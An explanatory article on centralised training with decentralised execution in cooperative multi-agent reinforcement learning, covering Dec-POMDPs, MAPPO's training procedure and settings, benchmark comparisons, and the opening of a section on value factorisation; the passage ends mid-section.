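# Centralised training with decentralised execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why the learned policies stay fixed after deployment

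## Teams of agents that train together and act separately

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is a way to train a team of artificial decision-makers, or agents. During training, one learning process uses every agent's observations and actions, and often the full state of a simulated world. After training, each agent acts alone, using only its own observations. Researchers use CTDE mostly for cooperative tasks, in which all the agents earn one shared reward. It is the dominant approach to such tasks, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

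CTDE is an approach to reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts it by changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Many methods also train a second network, the critic, whose estimates of future reward help to evaluate the choices of the first network, the actor. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) treats the policy and the learning algorithm as separate parts of a system. An agent can keep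 using its policy after the algorithm has stopped.

### Two robots in a kitchen

Suppose two robots run a small kitchen. One works at the stove, and the other fetches ingredients and bowls from the pantry. A wall keeps each robot from seeing most of what the other is doing. The pair earns 20 points for every soup it serves.

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple, or ordered list, of nine parts:

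$$\langle \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{S}, \{\mathbb{A}_i\}, T, \{\mathbb{O}_i\}, O, R, \mathcal{H}, \gamma \rangle$$

In the kitchen they stand for the following.

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states. A state records everything relevant at one moment: where both robots stand, what is in the pot, how many clean bowls remain.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to robot $i$, such as stirring, ladling or walking. One action from each robot makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
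- $T$ gives the probability that a joint action turns one state into another.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations robot $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action.
- $R$ gives the single reward that the robots share.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps until the task ends, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Most problems need only one of the two.

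Neither robot observes the state, so it usually pays each of them to remember. Robot $i$'s local history $h_i$ is the sequence of its own actions and observations so far, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. A joint policy is a set of policies, one for each agent. Since the robots choose without consulting each other, their probabilities multiply:

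$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The value of a joint policy is the team's expected shared return when every agent follows its part from the start. The robots have no individual scores. If the pantry robot drops a bowl just as the stove robot serves a soup, both receive a reward of 20 points for that step, and the algorithm has to learn from many such episodes that dropping bowls lowers the expected return.

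### Why separate views make the problem hard

If both robots could see the whole kitchen, they would lose nothing by acting separately. A planner could work out the best joint action for every state and give each robot a copy of the plan, and each robot would look up the state and perform its own part. The wall prevents this because neither robot can see the full state. The stove robot must pick an action that suits everything the pantry robot might have seen, and might therefore be doing.

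*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) measures the difference for tasks with a finite horizon. Finding the best policy for one agent that observes the full state is P-complete, so the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent with a partial view and NEXP-complete for two or more agents with separate partial views. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the NEXP-complete problem, and its worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

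The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle consists of tile types, rules about which types may touch, and a grid with exponentially more cells than the puzzle's description has symbols. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its cell without knowing which cell the other saw, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same correct tiling. The two policies of a team that never loses a point must therefore encode a correct tiling of the entire grid, so finding a perfect joint policy is as hard as solving the puzzle.

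By Amato's formula, an agent with $|\mathbb{O}_i|$ possible observations can have $(|\mathbb{O}_i|^{\mathcal{H}} - 1)/(|\mathbb{O}_i| - 1)$ different observation histories over $\mathcal{H}$ steps, and a deterministic policy assigns an action to each. With three observations, five actions and four steps, each robot has 40 histories and $5^{40}$ policies. Together, the two robots have $5^{80}$ joint policies, or about $10^{56}$, and a fifth step raises that to about $10^{169}$.

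These results describe the worst case, and the problem is easier for some teams. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that it is only NP-complete when the agents' observations together reveal the state and neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what it observes. Robots that hand each other bowls don't meet these conditions, because each robot's actions affect the other. In practice, learning methods aim for a good joint policy rather than the best one, and Amato knows of no multi-agent learning algorithm guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

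### What each agent may know, and when

A designer can allow one set of information during training and another during use. The literature distinguishes three combinations.

| Regime | What the learning algorithm uses | What determines an agent's action | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | Every agent's history, action and observation, and the shared reward | All the agents' histories, through a central controller | Constant communication; joint actions multiply with every added agent |
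| CTDE | The same, and possibly the true state | Its own history | A separate training phase, usually in a simulator |
| Decentralised training and execution | One agent's own history, action and observation, and the shared reward | Its own history | Each agent's problem shifts as its partners learn |

Because of the multiplication in the top row, a team of $N$ agents with ten actions each has $10^N$ joint actions, as Maisonhaute and colleagues point out. Central control is still feasible in some large systems. Amato gives the example of AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft that uses one central agent to command all the units.

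The third column is the same for CTDE and decentralised training, so teams trained either way act under the same restrictions and differ only in how they learned their policies. Rewards are also used only in training. Amato notes that policies in these models never take the reward as an input, so a trained agent can operate where nobody measures reward, although it cannot learn there by the same means. If agents must learn in the setting where they work, with no central phase beforehand, decentralised training is the only one of the three approaches available.

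*Coordination Matters* (2026) benchmarks nine methods from all three regimes on return, task completion, interference between agents, participation and coordination efficiency. No regime did best across all these measures, so CTDE's popularity does not show that it produces the best teams.

### From team theory to deep learning

The idea of centrally designing decisions for team members who will act on different information comes from economics and is older than reinforcement learning. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) proposed the team as a particularly simple form of organisation to study. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (Radner, 1959) showed how to compute optimal decision rules for one class of teams whose members act on different information.

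Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, worked through an example that contains most of CTDE in miniature. Several managers each hold a stock of one resource. A joint product needs one unit of every resource, and each resource also has a less valuable use of its own. Managers know their own stock and nobody else's, so anyone who commits too much to the joint product wastes the excess. Arrow proves that the best rule for manager $i$, with stock $x_i$, is to contribute

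$$\min(x^*, x_i)$$

where $x^*$ is a ceiling common to all the managers. Someone has to calculate the ceiling in advance, for the whole team at once, from the probabilities of different stocks. After that each manager applies it alone. The rule stays the same whatever the stocks turn out to be, while the amount a manager contributes varies with what is in the store.

Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the same arrangement with the Dec-POMDP in the early 2000s. Bernstein and colleagues described their subject as centralised planning for distributed agents. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) describe a planner that has the complete model, computes the joint policy off-line and distributes it to agents "who then merely execute the plans on-line". While acting, each agent has only the joint policy and its own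 history.

Planning of this sort needs a full model of the task, but learning can do without one. In *Rehearsal Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Decentralized Plans*, Kraemer and Banerjee (2013) applied the same division to learning. They let agents "rehearse" with information they would later lack, while learning policies that do not rely on it. Maisonhaute and colleagues credit the first CTDE method to the journal version, Kraemer and Banerjee's *Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a rehearsal for decentralized planning* (2016). In the same year, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applied the scheme to deep neural networks. Its agents could exchange anything during learning, but only limited messages afterwards. Some later deep methods, such as VDN and QMIX, learn a value estimate for each agent and combine these into a team estimate. Others,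 such as MADDPG, COMA and the now standard MAPPO, pair separate actors with a critic that has access to central information.

These methods vary widely, and the term CTDE has no precise boundary. Amato writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it, and he applies it to any method in which central information or coordination is available during training but not during execution. *ACPO* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, requiring the agents to have separate policies throughout training as well. Amato would count methods that train one joint policy and then distil it into separate policies for the agents, but the narrower usage excludes them. Under both usages, the deployed agents act on local information, and neither specifies whether their weights may change after deployment.

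### Partners that learn

Central information is attractive in training partly because each agent's learning changes the results of the other agents' actions. Suppose the stove robot ladles soup, which lands in a bowl only if the pantry robot is holding one out. Early in training, the pantry robot does so one time in five, so four ladlings in five end on the floor. Some thousands of episodes later, it holds out a bowl nine times in ten. The same action in the same state now nearly always succeeds, so what the stove robot first learned about ladling is no longer correct.

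The kitchen itself has not changed. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, writes the point as a formula, shown here for two agents whose policies depend on the state:

$$P_e(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, \pi_2^e(a_2 \mid s)$$

On the right, $P$ describes how the world responds to both agents, and it is constant. The partner's policy $\pi_2^e$ has an index $e$ for the episode because it changes as the partner learns. Averaging over the partner's actions gives $P_e$, which describes how the world responds from the first agent's point of view, so $P_e$ also changes between episodes. Rewards change in the same way. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

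How much agents disrupt each other's learning by changing their policies during training depends on the method. Amato reports that agents which each run Q-learning, a basic value-learning algorithm, on their own data may never converge. Policy-gradient agents adjust their policies directly in the direction of more reward. Under mild assumptions, they converge to a local optimum if they all run the same algorithm and update in step on the data they generated together. Maisonhaute and colleagues say the problem is worst in decentralised training. A learner with access to its partners' actions or policies can distinguish a change in the partners from a change in the world, which is one of the main arguments for CTDE.

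The drift stops when the partners stop learning. An agent whose partners have fixed policies faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a partial view, and Amato notes that the hidden state of this problem includes the partners' histories. A partner may therefore behave differently at noon than it did in the morning, even though its policy hasn't changed, because it has seen more.

### Fixed weights and fixed behaviour

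Most deployed teams have fixed weights, meaning the numbers in their policy networks no longer change. Their behaviour can still change because a policy maps histories to actions, and the history grows with every step. Many policies for partially observable tasks use a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the episode in an internal state and updates it with each new observation.

The trained stove robot might work one day with a partner who leaves clean bowls on the left-hand counter, and another day with a partner who leaves them on the right. After a few soups, the robot's internal state differs between the two days, so the same weights can send it left on one day and right on the other. Amato describes a related effect within a single team. Designers often give all agents one shared network, but the agents can still act differently because their histories differ.

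Memory makes such a response possible but does not guarantee it. A purely reactive policy depends only on the current observation, so it cannot use what a partner did five minutes ago. A recurrent policy can, but if every partner in training left the bowls on the left, the policy was never rewarded for tracking their location, and it may keep reaching to the left for as long as it runs.

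## How MAPPO trains a joint policy

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) adapts a popular single-agent algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to teams with a shared reward. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested it on four families of cooperative games to see whether a well-configured version could match more specialised methods. Many researchers believed at the time that PPO needed too much data to be practical for teams.

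MAPPO's actor maps one agent's observation to a probability for each action, and its critic uses central information to estimate the return still to come. Independent PPO (IPPO) is the same except that its critic uses only one agent's local observation. Training repeats the same cycle thousands of times. In each cycle, the team plays with its current actors, and the algorithm scores the actions, adjusts both networks and then deletes the data.

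### Collecting a batch

The weights don't change while the team plays. In the kitchen example, the actor might give the pantry robot a probability of 0.2 for holding out a bowl and 0.5 for walking to the shelf at a given step. The program then draws one action at random according to these probabilities, so that the robots also try actions that currently look second-best.

Meanwhile the critic estimates the return from the global state, which the simulator supplies but neither robot sees. The estimate does not affect what the robots do next. The program stores it for later, along with the state, each robot's observation and action, and the shared reward.

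Many copies of the simulation run in parallel. On the StarCraft tasks described below, Yu and colleagues ran eight copies for 400 steps each, so a batch held 3,200 steps. Each agent's observation and action at each step form one training example, so a team of 27 produces 86,400 examples per batch. A budget of ten million steps allows about 3,100 batches.

### From rewards to advantages

A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was good, since the soup that earns 20 points now may depend on an onion fetched a minute ago. The algorithm instead asks whether things went better than the critic expected. For one step the answer is

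$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $V_\phi(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate for the global state $s_t$, computed with the critic's weights $\phi$. Suppose the designer also pays the team 1 point whenever the pantry robot hands over a bowl. The critic valued the state before a handover at 4 and the state after it at 5. With a discount of 0.99, the one-step error is

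$$1 + 0.99 \times 5 - 4 = 1.95$$

so the step turned out 1.95 points better than expected.

This figure leans heavily on the critic's estimate of the next state, which is unreliable early in training. Adding up the actual rewards until the end of the episode would avoid that, but the total would then depend on luck in every later step. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise that adds up the one-step errors with shrinking weights:

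$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The sum runs to the end of the recorded play. The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0, which keeps only the first error, to 1, which relies least on the critic. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.95, so each error counts 0.9405 times as much as the one before. If the stove robot spills some soup on the next step and produces an error of −0.5, the errors from the two steps give the handover an advantage of $1.95 - 0.47 = 1.48$. The program then rescales the advantages across the batch, which the examples below leave out.

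When both robots share a reward and a critic input, they also share the advantage. If the stove robot was stirring an empty pot during the handover, the update makes the stirring more likely too, and only later episodes can correct the mistake. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) contrasts this with COMA, an earlier method that gives each agent its own advantage by comparing its action with its alternatives while holding its partners' actions constant.

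### Updating the actor

The algorithm now changes the actor's weights to increase this objective:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i^{(k)} A_i^{(k)},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i^{(k)},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i^{(k)}\big) + \sigma\, S[\pi_\theta(o_i^{(k)})]\Big]$$

$$\rho_i^{(k)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^{(k)} \mid o_i^{(k)})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_i^{(k)} \mid o_i^{(k)})}$$

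- $B$ is the number of steps in the batch and $n$ the number of agents; $i$ and $k$ count through them.
- $\theta$ stands for the actor's weights now, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for its weights when the team collected the batch.
- $o_i^{(k)}$ and $a_i^{(k)}$ are agent $k$'s observation and action at step $i$, and $A_i^{(k)}$ is the advantage from GAE.
- $\rho_i^{(k)}$ is the probability ratio: how likely the action is under the new weights, relative to the old ones.
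- $\mathrm{clip}(x, a, b)$ replaces $x$ by $a$ if it is below $a$, and by $b$ if it is above $b$. The setting $\epsilon$ fixes the width of the permitted range.
- $S$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is 0 for an actor certain of its choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient $\sigma$ sets how strongly the objective rewards this randomness, which keeps the agents exploring.

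Suppose the actor gave holding out a bowl a probability of 0.2 during play and gives it 0.3 after some adjustment, so the ratio is 1.5. With the advantage of 1.95 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the unclipped term is $1.5 \times 1.95 = 2.925$ and the clipped term is $1.2 \times 1.95 = 2.34$. The objective uses the smaller term, which stays at 2.34 for any ratio above 1.2, so this example no longer pushes the probability up. Clipping doesn't bring the ratio back to 1.2, and the ratio can still rise further because all the examples share the same weights, so an adjustment made for other examples can also change it.

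With an advantage of −1.95, the same ratio gives −2.925 unclipped and −2.34 clipped, so the minimum is now the unclipped value. The actor has made a bad action more likely, and the gradient still lowers that action's probability. Clipping takes effect for bad actions only when the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move a policy in the direction indicated by the batch's advantages, but it does not limit corrections to moves in the opposite direction.

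At the first update after collection, the old and new weights are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping begins to matter when the algorithm goes over the same batch again. MAPPO typically makes five to fifteen complete passes, called epochs, over each batch.

### Updating the critic and discarding the data

The critic learns from the same batch by reducing its own loss:

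$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_i^{(k)}) - \hat{R}_i\big)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\phi(s_i^{(k)}),\, V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_i^{(k)}) - \epsilon,\, V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_i^{(k)}) + \epsilon) - \hat{R}_i\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat{R}_i$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $i$ onwards, $V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}$ is the critic's estimate at collection time, and $s_i^{(k)}$ is the critic's input for agent $k$. The critic's estimates are on a normalised scale, on which returns have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. Suppose the estimate was 0.4 at collection time, the target is 1.0, and training has since raised the estimate to 0.7. The first squared error is 0.09. Clipping reduces the estimate to 0.6, so the second squared error is 0.16. The loss uses the larger error, which stays the same if the estimate rises further, so it stops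 pushing the estimate towards the target until the next batch. The implementation by Yu and colleagues replaces the squared error with a Huber loss, which grows more slowly for very large errors.

After the last epoch, the program deletes the batch and the team starts playing again with the new actor. The advantages measure how well actions worked under the old policies, and the ratio can correct for only a small departure from them. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) also points out that MAPPO clips each agent's ratio without regard to the changes the other agents are making. After several epochs, an agent's old data therefore reflect policies that its partners no longer follow.

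MAPPO is on-policy, so it uses each episode for one round of updates and then discards it, keeping only the change to the weights. Off-policy methods keep their data much longer. QMIX, a value-based method and one of the main baselines in these tests, stored up to 5,000 past episodes and learned from 32 at a time.

### One network for the whole team

The equations above use one set of weights $\theta$ for every agent, which is called parameter sharing. Yu and colleagues used it wherever the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions. The input can include a number that identifies the agent, so agents can act differently even when they have seen the same things. In the one task where the agents' observations and actions differed, which paired a speaker with a listener, each agent had its own networks.

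Teams that shared a network won more often than teams with separate networks on each of ten StarCraft maps, and the difference was large on hard maps. The gap was under one percentage point on the easy map 1c3s5z, but shared teams won 88.3% of games on 6h_vs_8z against 11.4% for separate networks, and 90.6% on MMM2 against 13.0%. Part of the reason is that a network shared by six agents learns from six times as many examples per batch as a separate one. We can't tell from this comparison how the separate networks would have done with six times as much play.

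Sharing a network also makes the distinction between MAPPO and IPPO less clear. Amato classes IPPO with a shared network as a CTDE method, since pooling all the agents' data is a form of centralised training even if the critic receives only local observations.

Many recent comparisons don't use parameter sharing. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns it off by default. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, avoided it because shared weights can confuse comparisons between tasks in which agents need different skills. Sharing can limit the performance of such teams. Because some studies share weights and others don't, two results reported for MAPPO may come from rather different systems.

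### Memory in the actor

In the formulas, which follow Yu and colleagues, the actor chooses from a single observation, but in most of their experiments the actor was recurrent, with a gated recurrent unit (GRU) as its memory. The program resets this memory at the start of each episode and stores its contents at every step.

The program cuts each episode into chunks of ten steps and starts each chunk from the stored memory. It then works backwards through the chunk to find how the weights should change. The memory can carry information through a whole episode, but the algorithm traces its effect on later actions across ten steps at most. A robot that needs to remember for several minutes where its partner leaves the bowls therefore gets little direct training in doing so.

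MAPPO also does not require actors with memory. On 6h_vs_8z and another hard map, corridor, the chosen actor was a plain network that saw only the current observation. On two other maps, it saw the last four observations. MAPPO's best-known results therefore include teams whose agents could respond to their partners' earlier actions only through effects that were still visible.

To measure how much memory contributes, Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without a recurrent actor on 37 scenarios from several benchmark suites. They used ten random seeds (independent training runs) per configuration. The trained agents' actions depended statistically on their histories in all 37 scenarios, but memory significantly raised the return in only 16. It helped on every StarCraft-like map and on none of the 16 Overcooked layouts, where the cooking task is much like our robots' task.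 The gain was also not significant in Hanabi, a card game where players have to infer their own cards from their partners' hints. These results cover only IPPO and MAPPO, which may have failed to learn a use for memory in Hanabi.

### What the critic receives

"Global state" can mean several things, and Yu and colleagues compared four versions on StarCraft, where the environment supplies a state of its own.

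- *Concatenated local observations* join what all the agents see into one long vector. Its length grows with the team, and it lacks anything that no agent can see.
- The *environment-provided state* describes every unit from a neutral viewpoint, with its health, its distance from the centre of the map and so on. It leaves out details such as which moves and attacks are open to a particular agent.
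- The *agent-specific state* adds one agent's local observation to the environment-provided state, so the critic gives each agent its own estimate.
- The *feature-pruned state* is the agent-specific state without the features that appear twice.

Concatenated observations did worst, especially with many agents. The environment-provided state did better but fell behind on difficult maps. Both agent-specific versions did well, and pruning helped on a few maps, raising the win rate on 27m_vs_30m from 85.9% to 93.8%. The critic worked well when its input combined the global view with the agent's own situation and was no longer than necessary. Adding more central information did not always improve it.

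Another difficulty in StarCraft is that agents die partway through an episode while the team goes on collecting reward. In most maps, an agent is dead for about a fifth of the recorded steps. The usual critic input for a dead agent mixes zeros with live information, and the critic estimates value poorly from it. MAPPO replaces this input with zeros plus the agent's ID number, which worked clearly better than leaving the input alone or dropping the steps after death.

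### Five settings that affect the result

The choice of critic input is one of five factors that Yu and colleagues found especially influential. They varied each in turn.

**Value normalisation.** The returns the critic must predict change greatly as the team improves. Normalising these targets with a running mean and standard deviation never hurt performance and often improved it a good deal. It was essential in Spread, where agents must position themselves on separate landmarks and returns range from below −200 to 0.

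**Critic input.** The recommendation is to include both local and global features and to avoid needless duplication.

In single-agent control, PPO commonly splits a batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches, updates the weights after each, and repeats this for tens of epochs. MAPPO did badly with much less data reuse. In the StarCraft tests, it converged to worse policies with 15 epochs, most obviously on MMM2 and corridor, but worked well with 5 or 10. Using the whole batch for each update gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. With four mini-batches, MAPPO solved none of the selected maps. Every setting worked on the easy particle-world tasks, where 15 epochs sped up learning.

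A clipping range of $\epsilon = 0.05$ slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high and steady final results, while values of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. The advice is to stay below 0.2, but the main StarCraft experiments used exactly 0.2 on 19 of the 22 maps listed, so the case for very tight clipping is weaker than the advice suggests.

MAPPO's final performance was poor when the batch was smaller than some critical size. Increasing the batch beyond that size brought little further gain and could waste data, since the team plays longer before each update.

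Yu and colleagues hypothesise that using fewer epochs and a narrower clipping range helps because it limits how much each agent's partners change in one update, which could keep learning stable. Their experiments did not isolate this mechanism. Too many epochs could also do harm by making the networks overfit to one batch.

Small changes to individual policies compound because the joint policy multiplies the agents' probabilities. If 27 agents each make their chosen action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 137 times as likely. With a factor of 1.05 per agent, it becomes about 3.7 times as likely. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) measured the change in StarCraft teams by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. With the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, the average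 change per policy stayed below 0.2. Without clipping, it spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. Summed over the team, the change grew nearly in proportion to the number of agents, which supports tighter clipping for larger teams. The number of epochs affected the change less, so the measurements give less support to the idea that limiting epochs helps for the same reason.

These settings are now common. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single mini-batch for MAPPO by default, with a recurrent actor and the same discount and $\lambda$. The robustness study from 2025 uses five epochs.

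### The first benchmark results

The results that made MAPPO a standard method date from 2021 and 2022. In all of them, the agents played with the partners they had trained with.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. On 6h_vs_8z, six hydralisks face eight zealots, and on 27m_vs_30m, 27 marines face 30. Yu and colleagues trained each method for up to ten million steps with six random seeds, and took the median win rate over sets of 32 evaluation games. The table shows results on five of the harder maps, with standard deviations in brackets. The MAPPO results use the feature-pruned critic input.

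| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3% (3.7) | 84.4% (33.3) | 9.4% (2.0) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8% (2.4) | 69.5% (11.8) | 39.1% (9.8) |
| corridor | 100.0% (1.2) | 98.4% (3.1) | 84.4% (2.5) |
| MMM2 | 90.6% (2.8) | 86.7% (7.3) | 87.5% (2.6) |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4% (34.0) | 82.8% (19.1) | 82.8% (5.3) |

MAPPO and QMIX differ greatly on 6h_vs_8z but hardly at all on the last two maps. Some of the gap on 6h_vs_8z came from the input rather than the algorithm. QMIX's win rate there rose from 9.4% to 39.8% when it received the agents' local observations along with the environment's state. IPPO's median is close to MAPPO's on most maps, but its spread on 6h_vs_8z shows that some training runs performed very poorly. MAPPO matched or beat RODE, a more specialised method, on 10 of 14 maps with the same amount of data.

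The maps turned out to be a weak test of coordination under partial views. Tessera and colleagues cite later work which found that many of them can be won without using the agents' observations, so a team could win by learning a good sequence of moves in advance.

In the Google Research Football tasks, a few agents try to score against scripted opponents. In a three-against-one attack, MAPPO scored in 88.0% of attempts, compared with 8.1% for QMIX and 76.6% for CDS, a method with an added exploration reward. In the hard version of the counterattack, MAPPO scored in 77.4% of attempts, QMIX in 3.2% and CDS in 58.4%. MAPPO also beat TiKick, which was pretrained on a large dataset of recorded play, in three of the four scenarios with results for both. Every agent in these tasks observes the full state, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm there. The results are therefore evidence that PPO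 works well in these tasks, but they don't test whether central information helps.

Hanabi distinguishes the two methods more clearly. Players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints so the team can lay cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards as input. MAPPO was compared with the value-based methods SAD and VDN, whose scores came from an earlier study. Training ran for up to ten billion steps, and the table gives average scores over at least three seeds.

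| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | SAD | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.87 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.69 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.27 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 22.06 | 21.28 |

With two players, the four methods score almost the same. MAPPO's lead over IPPO then grows with each added player, reaching 2.29 points with five. This is the study's best evidence that a centralised critic can help, though it comes from a single game and few training runs.

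### MAPPO among current methods

MAPPO is still one of the most reliable general methods, but it is no longer the strongest on many tasks. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) compared eleven algorithms on fully cooperative tasks with no opposing team. They counted MAPPO among the four most consistent, along with QPLEX, CDS and MAA2C. It had or tied for the best average in Spread and in Pressure Plate, where agents stand on plates to open doors for one another.

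MAPPO did less well in other tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, its average return was 17.1, against 24.1 for HAPPO and 27.4 for CDS. MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic method without clipping, beat it in foraging tasks with larger teams. In the Overcooked layout Asymmetric Advantages, MAA2C averaged 488 points and MAPPO 0.3, but in the Cramped Room layout they scored 287 and 280. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran MAPPO with its library's default settings and did little tuning. MAPPO is sensitive to its settings, so this may partly explain the score of 0.3.

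HAPPO is the newer variant closest to MAPPO. It updates the agents one after another, and each update accounts for the changes already made to earlier agents. Le and Ta compared it with MAPPO and with their own modification, clip-HAPPO. Clip-HAPPO did best on two of three very hard StarCraft maps. MAPPO was slightly ahead on 27m_vs_30m, where all the units are alike, and behind on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where they differ. Every agent had a separate network, so the comparison excluded parameter sharing, which Le and Ta describe as MAPPO's main advantage.

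A different line of work replaces the separate actors with a sequence model. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which outperformed MAPPO and HAPPO on StarCraft and football. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) still treated MAT as the state of the art and matched it with a network that needs less compute. However, MAT chooses the agents' actions in turn, each depending on the ones before it. Agents that must act alone cannot do this, so MAT's lead over MAPPO partly reflects an easier problem. The comparison by Papadopoulos and colleagues used MAT-DEC, a version whose agents act separately, which was among the best in the warehouse but did poorly in foraging and Overcooked.

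Two recent methods beat MAPPO on StarCraft while keeping execution decentralised. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refines the advantage to better reflect what individual agents and groups contributed. Its method significantly outperformed MAPPO on SMACv2, a harder version of the benchmark with randomised battles. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear lead over MAPPO on three of the original maps, including corridor and 6h_vs_8z, where MAPPO progressed slowly and erratically. MAPPO had won 100% and 88% of games on those two maps in 2021, so the newer result is mostly about learning speed.

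MAPPO needs a lot of data because it discards every batch after training on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists its greater need for rollouts and on-policy samples as its main limitation, and its strong stability as its main strength. The limitation matters more when interaction with the environment is scarce than when computing time is. In the runs by Papadopoulos and colleagues, MAPPO took an average of 12 hours on a warehouse task, QPLEX two days and 17 hours, and CDS three days and two hours, all for the same number of steps. In a fast simulator, collecting new data can take less time than making careful use of old data.

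Model-based methods save the most data by learning a model of the environment and using it to plan or to generate imagined play. *MATCHA* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods often need fewer real steps than model-free ones like MAPPO but can take several days to train. Its system ran up to 16.3 times faster than earlier model-based methods by keeping play, planning and learning on the graphics processor. This makes model-based methods more practical where real play is expensive, as it is for physical robots.

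MAPPO has not outperformed IPPO in every test. In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) built a battle simulator in which units see only a fan-shaped area in front of them, and ran both methods on eight scenarios with five seeds each. Both performed strongly in most scenarios, but IPPO beat MAPPO in three. Lee and colleagues suggest that a centralised critic can generalise poorly or give misleading estimates, depending on what is hidden from the agents and what the global state contains.

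## What central information contributes during training and what is discarded afterwards

MAPPO puts its central information into a critic. Value factorisation, another large family of CTDE methods, usually has no separate actor. Each agent learns a score for each of its own actions and takes the highest-scoring one. The algorithm uses central information when it combines these scores during training.

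### Adding the agents' values: VDN

Value factorisation builds on Q-learning, which estimates the expected return from taking a given action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a team, Q-learning estimates a joint value $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ for every joint action $\mathbf{a}$ after the joint history $\mathbf{h}$. Each update requires finding the largest of these values, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions.

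*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced VDN, which avoids this search by approximating the joint value with a sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

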